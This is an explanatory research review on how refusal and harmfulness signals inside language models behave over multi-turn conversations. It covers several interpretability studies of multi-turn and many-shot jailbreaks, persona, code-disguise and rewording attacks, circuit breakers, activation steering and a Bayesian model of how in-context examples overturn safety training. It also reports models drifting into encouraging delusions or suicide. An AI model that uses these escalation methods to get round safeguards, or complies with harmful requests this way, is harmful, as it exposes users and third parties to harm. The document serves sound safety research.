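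A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The person who replied conceded that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting words of refusal. If the direction pushes the model towards the word "No", the test could miss a change in how harmful the model takes the request to be.

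Later evidence supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal, but not uniformly. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial effect of 23% disappeared in a stricter test that used pushes of equal size and compared them with random directions.

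### Two forms of reinterpretation

Activations with a low refusal projection can have very different harmfulness projections. Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers. Let the refusal axis be (1, 0) and the harmfulness axis be (0.2, 0.98), which are almost perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues measured refusal and harmfulness at different tokens, but this example uses a single activation for simplicity. A harmful request that the model refuses might have the activation (2.0, 2.0). The table compares it with two activations that might occur later in a conversation.

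| Activation | Refusal reading | Harmfulness reading |
|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 2.0) | 2.0 | 2.36 |
| (0.3, 2.0) | 0.3 | 2.02 |
| (0.3, 0.0) | 0.3 | 0.06 |

For (0.3, 2.0), the harmfulness reading is $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.98 \times 2.0 = 2.02$. A researcher who measured only refusal would think the last two states were the same, but the model registers a great deal of harm in one and almost none in the other. Because the axes are not quite perpendicular, the harmfulness reading also falls slightly between the first two rows, from 2.36 to 2.02, although the second number hasn't changed. A small fall in harmfulness alongside a large fall in refusal is therefore poor evidence that the request looks less harmful.

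These states correspond to two ways of reinterpreting a request. At (0.3, 0.0), the model no longer registers harm, as when the bookshop's customer says she has finished the novel. At (0.3, 2.0), the model registers harm but complies. For example, the customer might say she hasn't read the book but enjoys mysteries more when she knows the ending. The answer is still a spoiler, but the shop's rule no longer seems to apply to her.

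Depletion also predicts (0.3, 2.0), because a worn-down model would refuse less while its harmfulness reading stayed the same. Reinterpretation could still produce this result, because the harmfulness direction captures only part of how a model represents a request. But the model would then have to represent something else about the request differently, such as its apparent purpose, and that change should have the same effect in a fresh conversation with no earlier refusals. A fall in the harmfulness reading is easier to interpret, because depletion gives no reason to expect one.

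### Training the two directions to move together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found both states in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For three kinds of successful attack, they measured harmfulness and refusal at a late layer, where the two directions are most distinct. When the attack gave the model a persona to play, the harmfulness reading stayed high and the refusal reading was low. When it disguised the request as computer code, both were low. When it reworded the request, the harmfulness reading was low and the refusal reading was high, yet the models complied, so a high refusal reading doesn't guarantee a refusal.

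Harm sometimes registered too late. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, the activations for the persona and rewording attacks looked like those for other harmful replies, although the model was already complying. Chua and colleagues therefore trained models to raise both readings together, before and during the reply. For a harmful request, the main part of the training minimises

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

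where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the two readings, expressed as cosines, and $m$ is a target level. The loss reaches zero only when both readings are at least $m$. For harmless requests, a matching term penalises either reading for rising above zero. Further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its ordinary answers close to what they were.

HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen. The data alone don't explain the improvement, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate only to 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen. It also made Llama refuse 23.9% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 3.5% after HARC.

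The training helped least against requests disguised as code, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues explain that the training can strengthen a harmfulness signal but can't create one, and the disguised requests produced almost none. This supports treating the two forms of reinterpretation as different problems. Linking refusal to harmfulness helps when a model detects harm but still complies. If the model doesn't detect the harm, that has to be fixed first. The link could also cause unwanted refusals that tests with harmless requests would miss. For example, a model that refuses whenever it detects harm would turn away the customer who wants to know the ending in advance.

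### What a falling projection cannot show

Suppose a researcher records the refusal projection at every turn of a conversation and finds that it falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.3. The model computes the projection afresh from the context each time rather than drawing down a stored reserve, and the reading at turn 11 affects turn 12 only through the text. The fall shows that the later context produces a lower reading, but it doesn't show which part of the context is responsible.

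All four explanations are compatible with such a fall. The earlier refusals, a new reading of the request, or the amount of text could each have lowered the projection. Independent retries are also possible, because the projection can fall while the chance of refusal stays the same.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) gives an example of that last possibility. It compares models with compressed versions that store their weights less precisely. In Qwen2.5-3B, compression lowered the refusal projection by 0.80 in a setting where it also changed the model's behaviour, and by 1.42 in a setting where it didn't.

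Refusals can also disappear for reasons largely unrelated to this direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, along a direction nearly perpendicular to refusal. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the replies were incoherent or only partly harmful. Removing the persona component at a late layer restored refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random component had no effect. Strengthening the refusal direction barely helped at an early layer but restored many refusals at late layers. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal but that the persona keeps it from reaching the reply. If a conversation had the same effect, a researcher who measured refusal only at an early layer might see no change.

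A fall in the refusal projection may not be specific to refusal. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests of GPT-OSS-20B, the projection moved towards compliance as the reasoning contained stronger excuses for a request. But projections onto random directions, chosen to match the usual variation in the activations, moved just as far about one time in five.

The direction may also represent something different later in a conversation, as *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports for directions that represent factuality. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found this problem in probes that detect when a request leaves out necessary information. In three of four models, probes trained on single messages did no better than chance on conversations, and sometimes did worse. New probes trained on conversations worked well, so the models still represented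 the information, but along a different direction. If the same is true of refusal, a measurement along a direction found with single requests could fall during a conversation even if the model stayed just as ready to refuse.

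## What happens to these signals over a conversation

The experiments that separated harmfulness from refusal used single requests. Two later studies tracked harmfulness through whole conversations, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found that a harmful reply registers as less harmful when the model reads more of the conversation before it. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that harmful conversations become easier to tell from harmless ones as they go on. The first result suggests that models comply because the harm no longer registers, while the second suggests that they comply even though it does.

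### The same reply with more of the conversation before it

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, studied two versions of Llama-3-8B, the standard chat model and one with "circuit breakers". Circuit breakers are extra training that turns the model's activations for harmful text at right angles to their original direction, which is meant to break off a harmful reply. In earlier tests, single-message attacks that the training hadn't covered succeeded against the protected model 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues used an automated attacker that starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, building on the model's own answers. It tried ten harmful goals 20 times each and succeeded 64.2% of the time against the standard model and 54.2% against the protected one.

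For closer study, the researchers conducted five such conversations by hand, each ending in a harmful reply from the protected model. They kept that final reply fixed and varied $m$, the number of turns the model read. At $m = 1$ the model read only the last user message and the reply, at $m = 2$ it also read the turn before, and so on back to the beginning. A probe then classified each token of the final reply as harmful or harmless. Because the reply was always the same, any difference in the probe's classifications must come from the earlier text.

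The researchers trained the probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. The probes classified 99.7% of the test examples correctly for the standard model and 99.9% for the protected one. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have split their data by token, so tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and test sets.

In both models, the share of tokens that the probe classified as harmful tended to fall as $m$ rose. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn, except in one of the five conversations. With the full conversation included, the activations for the final reply were closer to those for harmless replies than to those for harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt request for the same thing, the probe classified far more of the reply as harmful.

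Depletion doesn't predict such a fall, and these conversations leave few refusals in the context anyway. In the example in Bullwinkel and colleagues' main text, the model answers every question. Husieva and Alvarez note that the automated form of this attack removes refused turns from the context. If the context contains no refusals, the depletion term in the log-odds formula is zero however long the conversation gets.

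The researchers added turns from the end backwards, so the first one added is the second-to-last turn of the conversation. The sharp drop at that step shows that the most recent exchange has a large effect on the model's reading, but not that the reading changed suddenly at some point during the conversation.

The last message may also make little sense by itself. If the bookshop's customer ends with "And which of them did it?", a model that reads only those words can't tell what she is asking. In the plots for two of the conversations, the activations at $m = 1$ formed a separate cluster. Part of the drop could therefore come from the question becoming clear rather than from it looking more innocent.

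The probe may also be responding to some other difference between its single-turn training data and these conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. The Google DeepMind paper *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* shows how much a reading can shift. The researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then gave the model a role-play conversation about chakras, in which its character ends up claiming to be a god. After that, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, though the direction still separated true from false answers to general science questions.

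The model's answers had changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. So the direction seems to have tracked what counted as true for the character the model was playing, rather than simply breaking. A "harmless" reading late in an escalating conversation could likewise mean something like "acceptable here". That would still be reinterpretation, but it wouldn't show that the model had lost the information that the reply could hurt someone.

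### One long message in place of a conversation

Bullwinkel and colleagues also put each conversation into a single user message, with the user's questions and the model's earlier replies in their original order but without the markers that show which parts the model wrote. The probe's readings were nearly identical to those for the real conversations. The protected model also behaved mostly as it had before. It complied with four of the five long messages and refused the fifth, which came from the conversation that had been the exception to the sharp drop.

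This is close to the one-message test, where depletion predicts a firm refusal, but the model usually complied. The original conversations already counted against depletion, and the long message also rules out the explanation that taking part in the exchange wears the model down even when it doesn't refuse.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the two models give their own messages no more weight than the same text from a user. This also counts against an explanation like the one psychologists gave for the foot-in-the-door effect, in which a model that has agreed four times treats itself as a speaker who agrees. If that were so, it should matter whether the earlier replies are marked as the model's own. The Google DeepMind study supports the same conclusion, because replaying a conversation that Gemma never had shifted its factuality readings about as much as a conversation it did have.

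Reinterpretation and dilution both survive the test, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't try harmless filler of the same length to tell them apart.

They did try to find out which part of the text matters. In one version, they masked the model's earlier replies, so that the final reply could draw on the user's messages but not on those replies. In some conversations, more of the final reply registered as harmful, which means that the earlier replies had been helping to make it look harmless. In others, masking made much less difference, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible for making it look harmless. In the bookshop example, the corresponding question is whether the model's own ten turns of plot discussion make the ending seem like the natural next topic, or whether the customer's messages are enough.

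### Harmfulness at the end of the user's message

Husieva and Alvarez, at TELUS Digital, ran a larger study with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and three kinds of multi-turn attack. The first escalates gradually, like the conversations in the Microsoft study. The second approaches its goal indirectly through a network of related characters. In the third, several models plan the conversation and then carry it out. They ran each attack 20 times per goal, with up to ten turns each time.

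The researchers read the activation at the last token of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues had found the clearest signal of harmfulness in single requests. They computed harmfulness directions from 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic so that the topic would cancel out. They tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection, chosen to differ from the first. They arranged the context in four ways at each turn.

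| Arrangement | What the model read | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole conversation up to that turn | Reading the attack as it happened |
| No context | The current user message alone | Checking whether that message carries the signal by itself |
| Neutral context | Harmless filler turns to match the attack's depth, then the direct request | Separating the request's position from what came before it |
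| Compressed context | The whole conversation as one user message | Separating the content from the division into turns |

Their measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

The AUROC rose from the early turns to the late ones, most clearly for the first two kinds of attack, and was highest in the middle and late layers. The full context gave the best separation, and removing the history or compressing it into one message generally made it worse. A direction computed from the final turns of multi-turn conversations worked better than one from single requests or requests after filler. The signal therefore depends on the accumulated conversation as well as the latest message.

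Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, measured at the marker that ends the user's turn. This direction was only weakly aligned with harmfulness and separated the conversations less consistently. They conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

The success-or-failure direction is a rough substitute for a refusal direction, as they point out. They labelled a whole conversation a success if its final reply scored at least 0.5 on a 0-to-1 harmfulness scale, but an attack can also fail because the model gives a vague or harmless answer without refusing. Weak alignment with this direction is therefore weaker evidence about refusal than weak alignment with the direction in Zhao and colleagues' experiments would be.

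Husieva and Alvarez note that separability may rise simply because later turns state the harmful aim more openly. An attack that begins with innocent background questions is hard for a person or a probe to tell from an ordinary chat at turn 1, but much easier by turn 8. The rise would then reflect how people and programs write these attacks, and the model's interpretation of any given request could have stayed the same throughout.

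The directions may also pick up the style of the attacks. Directions computed from different kinds of attack had only low to moderate cosine similarity, and each usually worked best on the kind of attack it came from. If they all captured only harmfulness, they should have been more alike.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted how many tokens were on the harmful side of a fixed boundary. Husieva and Alvarez measured how well harmful and harmless examples separate, wherever the boundary between them has to be drawn. One measure can fall while the other rises, as in this invented example with normally distributed readings.

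| | Early turns | Late turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading, harmful conversations | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average reading, harmless conversations | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Harmful readings above a fixed boundary of 1.5 | 69% | 11% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Both studies could be right about the same conversation. A probe with its boundary at 1.5 would miss nearly all the harm in the late turns, but the harmful conversations would be easier to tell from the harmless ones than before, because the readings within each group have become more alike.

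They also read different positions. The Microsoft researchers read the model's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez read the end of the user's message, before the reply began. Readings at these positions can disagree even for a single message. Chua and colleagues found that reworded requests looked harmless until the reply was under way. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that activations in successful attacks often overlap with the harmless region at the end of the prompt and drift towards the harmful region as the model writes.

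So the position matters, but in those cases the harm is faint in the request and clear in the reply, while the two conversation studies taken together would suggest the reverse. The choice of position alone may not reconcile them, and the different training data could matter just as much. Using matched probes at both positions in the same conversations would show whether any conflict remains.

The closest thing to a direct conflict is over the single long message. Bullwinkel and colleagues found nearly the same readings as in the conversation, while Husieva and Alvarez generally found poorer separation. Perhaps compression matters more at the end of the user's message, because that token now closes a very long message instead of a short one. The number of conversations may also matter, since one study had five and the other had many. Poorer separation of harm in the long message doesn't support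 the depletion explanation, because the protected model usually complied with that message.

Their study supports only the narrow conclusion that, in five successful conversations with two closely related models, the earlier text made a harmful reply resemble harmless replies, as judged by probes trained on single exchanges. The larger study concludes that activations in three models contain information that distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones, and that this information becomes easier to read in later turns.

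Neither result shows that the model uses the information. Kwon gives an example of a signal that researchers can read but that has little effect on the reply. After a small model had begun to comply, a single direction in its activations separated replies that would refuse from replies that would comply, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. Pushing the activations along that direction restored refusals for at most 7% of harmful requests. Pushing them along the harmfulness direction did restore refusals, but it also caused the model to refuse harmless requests. Husieva and Alvarez ran no such test and describe their analysis as correlational. Their data show that researchers can detect the harm, but not that the model took account of it and complied anyway.

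### A sudden drop or a slow decline

Measurements of refusal itself could be more informative, because under depletion it should decline further with each refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that the refusal projection in Llama-3-8B fell from 2.35 for the direct request to 0.13 at the first turn of an attack, then to 0.08 and −0.01 at the next two.

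About 94% of the projection's total fall came at the first turn. An even decline would have been about 0.79 per turn. This pattern fits the conversation changing how the model reads the request from the start, rather than gradually wearing down its refusal. But the numbers come from one model and one kind of conversation. The other attacks that Li and colleagues compared often succeeded too, even though they left the projection substantially above zero, so a collapse of the refusal signal is only one of several ways a model can come to comply.

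Other signals do move gradually. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) examines contexts that contain a long series of harmful examples before the final request. The examples gradually move the activation for that request away from the region where the model would refuse. Adding one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end sharply reduces the attacks' success. Repeated refusals can't have caused the gradual shift, because the examples show a model complying. The quick recovery is also hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal draws on a reserve that runs down, since the old examples are all still in the context.

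The most detailed evidence on gradual change comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tracked a different signal. They had models play 275 characters and subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The resulting axis runs from unusual characters, such as a ghost or a hermit, to the default assistant. Other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. There were 100 conversations on each of four subjects.

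The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the nature of AI. The number of turns doesn't explain the difference, since conversations on every subject could run to 15 turns.

The researchers then asked what determines the position at each turn. Let $p_t$ be the projection at turn $t$ and $u_t$ the user's latest message. Two simple models are

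$$p_t = p_{t-1} - c(u_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_t = f(u_t)$$

If refusal wears down, each message subtracts from what was left, so the message should predict the change in the model's position from the previous turn. If the conversation reframes the request, the model takes up a position afresh in response to each message, so the message should predict the position itself. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in the change, which is much closer to what reframing predicts.

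A smooth decline on a graph can therefore come from messages that grow steadily more personal or strange, even if the previous position has little direct influence. However, the axis measures persona, which is related to refusal but not the same thing. Because the analysis pooled all four subjects, part of the predictive power may come from telling a coding question from a confession. Each user message was also a response to the conversation so far, so earlier turns still had an indirect effect.

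Lu and colleagues also describe a conversation in which the signal recovered. Qwen had taken on an unethical role at the first turn and answered several harmful questions. The user then asked some ordinary practical questions, and the projection returned to its normal range. Qwen had complied consistently before, but it refused the next harmful question in half of the sampled replies, even though the conversation was longer and the text that set up the role was still there. This single case shows that a model can become firmer without a fresh start, but it can't show how common this is.

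### One harmless exchange before the request

All the attacks described so far aim to change how the model responds, so they can't show what an ordinary earlier turn does. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a small check of this in *ALTSTEER*. They put a harmless question on a related topic, along with the model's answer, before each of 200 harmful requests, then measured the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the whole context.

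They computed their refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it accepted, so this direction should reflect harmfulness less than one computed by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The signal "fires" if the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction, averaged over all layers, is above zero.

| Set of harmful requests | Signal fires, request alone | Signal fires, after a harmless exchange |
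|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct (100 requests) | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| JailbreakBench (100 requests) | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Both | 93.0% | 89.5% |

The signal was set off by a net seven fewer requests out of 200. Kwon and colleagues don't report how many requests changed in each direction, so we can't tell whether this is more than noise. If seven requests stopped setting off the signal and none started, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time, but if twenty stopped and thirteen started, the difference would be unremarkable.

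Even if the loss is real, it is small compared with the drop in the attack on Llama-3-8B, where one turn removed nearly all of the refusal projection. The two measures aren't on the same scale, and a signal can weaken a lot without falling below zero. Still, the comparison suggests that an earlier turn has a large effect mainly because of what it contains. A harmless question about a related subject changes little about how the request looks.

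The check doesn't test depletion, because the harmless exchange contains no refusal. It also covers only two turns and measures the signal without reporting whether the model's replies changed. The same design could test depletion with an unrelated request that the model declines in place of the harmless question.

### Changing the signals during a conversation

To find out whether a shift in activations causes compliance, researchers have to change the activations directly, and most have done so only with isolated requests. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that nearly all evaluations of steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour) use single-turn prompts.

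Lu and colleagues come closest to a causal test in conversation. They set a floor under the projection on the assistant axis. Whenever an activation $h$ fell below the floor $\tau$ along the axis $v$, they raised it to that level:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the projection is already above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. On requests that came with instructions to play a harmful character, the floor cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on tests of ability. The researchers also replayed several long conversations with the same user messages. Without the floor, the models had drifted into encouraging delusions or isolation, and in one case suicide. With it, they hedged their claims, suggested seeking support from other people, or recognised signs of distress.

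Because the user's messages were identical, the change in activations must have caused the difference in the replies. This is better evidence than any correlation between a projection and a refusal rate. But the researchers selected the conversations as examples of drift, and raising the projection for every token of every reply also fills the later context with more careful replies. The experiment shows that drift away from the assistant contributes to these failures, but not what caused the drift, since a floor on the projection would help whether the cause was a change of role or some kind of wear.

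The role a model drifts into matters, as well as how far it drifts from the assistant. In a two-turn test, Lu and colleagues asked a model a harmless question in an assigned role, then a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon role gave more harmful replies than the angel role, although the two are about equally far from the assistant. A change in the role that the context sets up can explain this difference, but a single number for how much of the assistant remains can't.

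Interventions can also have the opposite effect late in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* describes pushing Gemma's activations along a direction that, in a fresh context, made it more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made the model more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. In a conversation about consciousness, it still made "yes" more likely. So a researcher who adds a refusal direction at turn 12 and sees no refusal can't conclude that the model has lost its capacity to refuse.

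The models in these experiments are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning. Scale could matter, since the Google DeepMind researchers found large shifts in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma but little change in the 4-billion one. Reasoning could matter too, since Yang and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can sustain a refusal even after researchers push its activations toward compliance. A projection taken before the reasoning begins would therefore miss part of the decision.

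A stronger test would use a reasoning model and a conversation in which it declines several unrelated requests before complying with a harmful one. Researchers would first recompute the harmfulness and refusal directions from late turns, then restore the reading along each direction, one at a time, to its level in a fresh conversation. If restoring the harmfulness reading brought back the refusal, the model had stopped representing the request as harmful. If only restoring the refusal reading did so, depletion would still be possible. Researchers would then replace the earlier refusals with harmless answers of the same length and check whether the refusal reading recovered without being artificially restored.

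## How evidence in a conversation adds up to a sudden change

Suppose the context of the bookshop's model already contains exchanges in which the assistant gave away the endings of other novels. Each exchange is a small piece of evidence that the assistant in this conversation reveals endings, despite the shop's instruction. The model may still refuse after one such exchange but comply after twenty-five. If it weighs the evidence the same way every time, it will refuse less often as these exchanges accumulate, and a graph of its refusals will look like wear even though its policy never changed.

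Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) express this idea as a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The paper concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context while its weights stay the same. Such learning can undo refusals. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) had already reported that models comply with harmful requests more often after reading many examples of undesirable behaviour.

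### From Bayes' rule to a curve

Let $c$ be a way of behaving, such as answering as a narcissist would, and let $c'$ stand for every other way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives the log-odds of $c$ after the model has read a context $x$:

$$\ln\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \ln\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which depend on how likely the behaviour is before any examples. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better $c$ predicts the examples than $c'$ does. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, turns the total back into a probability.

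If every example fitted $c$ and all of them counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, $N$. In practice, models gain less from each further example. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the $n$-th example adds an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The sum over $N$ examples is roughly

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

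If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of $N$, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

Researchers can also steer a model towards a behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. If the model represents the behaviour along that direction, a push of strength $m$ should raise the log-odds by a fixed amount $am$, whatever the context contains. Bigelow and colleagues treat this as a change to the prior. With $\lambda_0$ for the prior log-odds before steering, their final model is

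$$p(c \mid x) = \sigma\left(\lambda_0 + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right)$$

(An intermediate equation in the paper has reversed signs, which would make belief fall as examples accumulate. The final equation has the signs the right way round.)

### A worked example

The example in the table starts with prior log-odds of −4 and adds evidence of $0.8\sqrt{N}$. The last column shows the effect of raising the prior to −2 by steering.

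| Examples | Log-odds | Belief, prior −4 | Belief, prior −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% | 12% |
| 9 | −1.6 | 17% | 60% |
| 25 | 0.0 | 50% | 88% |
| 49 | 1.6 | 83% | 97% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 98% | over 99% |

The midpoint, where belief reaches 50%, comes when the evidence cancels the prior. That happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{\lambda_0 + am}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With a prior of −4, the midpoint is $(4/0.8)^2 = 25$ examples, and with a prior of −2 it is $(2/0.8)^2$, or about 6, so halving the gap cuts the number of examples to a quarter. The push adds 2 to the log-odds however many examples there are, but it raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples, by 38 points with 25 examples and by less than 2 points with 100.

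With a prior of −4, belief never rises by more than about two percentage points per added example, so the change doesn't look very sudden. It looks more sudden when the number of examples is plotted on a logarithmic scale, which squeezes the later examples together. Greedy decoding can still produce a real jump, where the behaviour would never appear after 24 examples but would appear every time after 26.

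### How well the curve fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of yes-or-no questions, each written around a persona that chat models normally avoid. One persona was psychopathic, one was Machiavellian and one was narcissistic. Another held that morality is an illusion, and the last held that life has no meaning. Each question asked the model whether it would make a certain statement. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona just by repeating one word.

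The context held up to 128 examples, each an earlier question with the persona's answer. For each persona, the researchers tested every combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, averaging the model's probabilities over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted $\lambda_0$, $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the 725 averages.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation between predicted and observed behaviour on data not used for fitting was 0.98 for that model, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B followed the same kind of curve but needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

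These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers held out steering strengths, usually three neighbouring ones at a time, so they mostly tested the formula between strengths it had already been fitted to. They did not test it on a new persona or a longer context. Many of the observed probabilities were also close to 1, and any curve that levels off in the right place will match those. The midpoints are a harder test because the answers change fastest there. The predicted and observed midpoints correlated at 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

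A harmless task helps rule out dilution as the whole explanation. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama financial sentences with the sentiment labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. The model gradually adopted the new labels, and the correlation was 0.96. Extra text might weaken the influence of safety training, but only the content of the examples could have taught the model an arbitrary new labelling.

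Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the same accumulation inside the model. They computed a direction for each of three personas and expressed Llama's activation just before its reply as a weighted mixture of these directions. Each persona's weight was about a third with no examples, and after 128 statements from one persona, that persona's weight was 0.95. They got a similar result with Qwen2.5-7B.

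Nobody knows the exact Bayesian answer for those personas, so Yan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. They made an exact comparison in small transformers they trained on sequences such as rolls of loaded dice, and the weights closely tracked the correct probabilities. When they replaced the weights with random ones, the models' predictions moved towards those the new weights implied. A transformer can therefore do this kind of updating, although large chat models may do something messier.

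### The difference from depletion

In the depletion example with repeated requests, the log-odds of refusal started at 3 and fell by 0.3 with each refusal. Here they would be $4 - 0.8\sqrt{N}$. Both give a falling S-shaped curve, and the two would be hard to tell apart by eye in noisy data. Steering doesn't separate them either, since a model that wears down would also keep refusing for longer if it started from a higher level.

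But the persona examples contain only questions and in-character answers, with no refusals to wear down, so depletion can't have produced these curves. Reinterpretation fits them better. In an ordinary chat, "you" in a question means the assistant. After fifty narcissistic answers, "you" more plausibly means a narcissist, so the model answers the same question differently.

The two explanations also disagree about contrary evidence. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues covers mixed examples, although their experiments don't. If $N_+$ examples fit the behaviour and $N_-$ contradict it, the evidence is

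$$\gamma N^{-\alpha}\,(N_+ - N_-), \qquad N = N_+ + N_-$$

Suppose the behaviour in the worked example is complying with a certain kind of request. Twenty-five examples of compliance raise the belief that the assistant complies from 2% to 50%. Ten refusals then lower it to 12%, and fifteen more return it to 2%, because each refusal is evidence that the assistant refuses. Under depletion, the same 25 refusals would instead leave the model less able to refuse.

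Later evidence seems able to reverse the effect of earlier evidence, at least in a simple setting. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models 100 coin flips. The first 50 came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the last 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. The models' estimates of the chance of heads rose and then came back down.

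The estimates fell faster than they would have if every flip counted equally. Gupta and colleagues fit them better by multiplying the weight of all earlier flips by a discount factor each time a new one arrived. The best-fitting factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.47, so the latest flip had more weight than all the earlier ones combined.

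A preference for recent evidence could explain why a single safe example at the end of a long harmful series sharply reduced compliance in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. If all examples counted equally, one refusal after a hundred examples of compliance would lower the belief in the worked example by only about a fifth of a percentage point. However, a discount of 0.47 can't be right for the persona questions, because the evidence would stop growing after a handful of examples. The same model apparently discounts earlier coin flips much faster than earlier persona answers, and neither formula explains the difference.

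### Safety training as a lower prior

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted an earlier Bayesian curve to Llama 3.1 8B with and without chat training. According to the fit, chat training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour. But with enough examples, belief in that behaviour approached its maximum in both versions.

In the worked example, training that moved the prior log-odds from −4 to −8 would raise the midpoint from 25 examples to 100. The model would be much safer in short conversations but would still give way in a long one that kept supplying the same kind of evidence. A developer who saw only the long conversations might conclude that refusal had worn out, when the evidence had outweighed the prior set by training.

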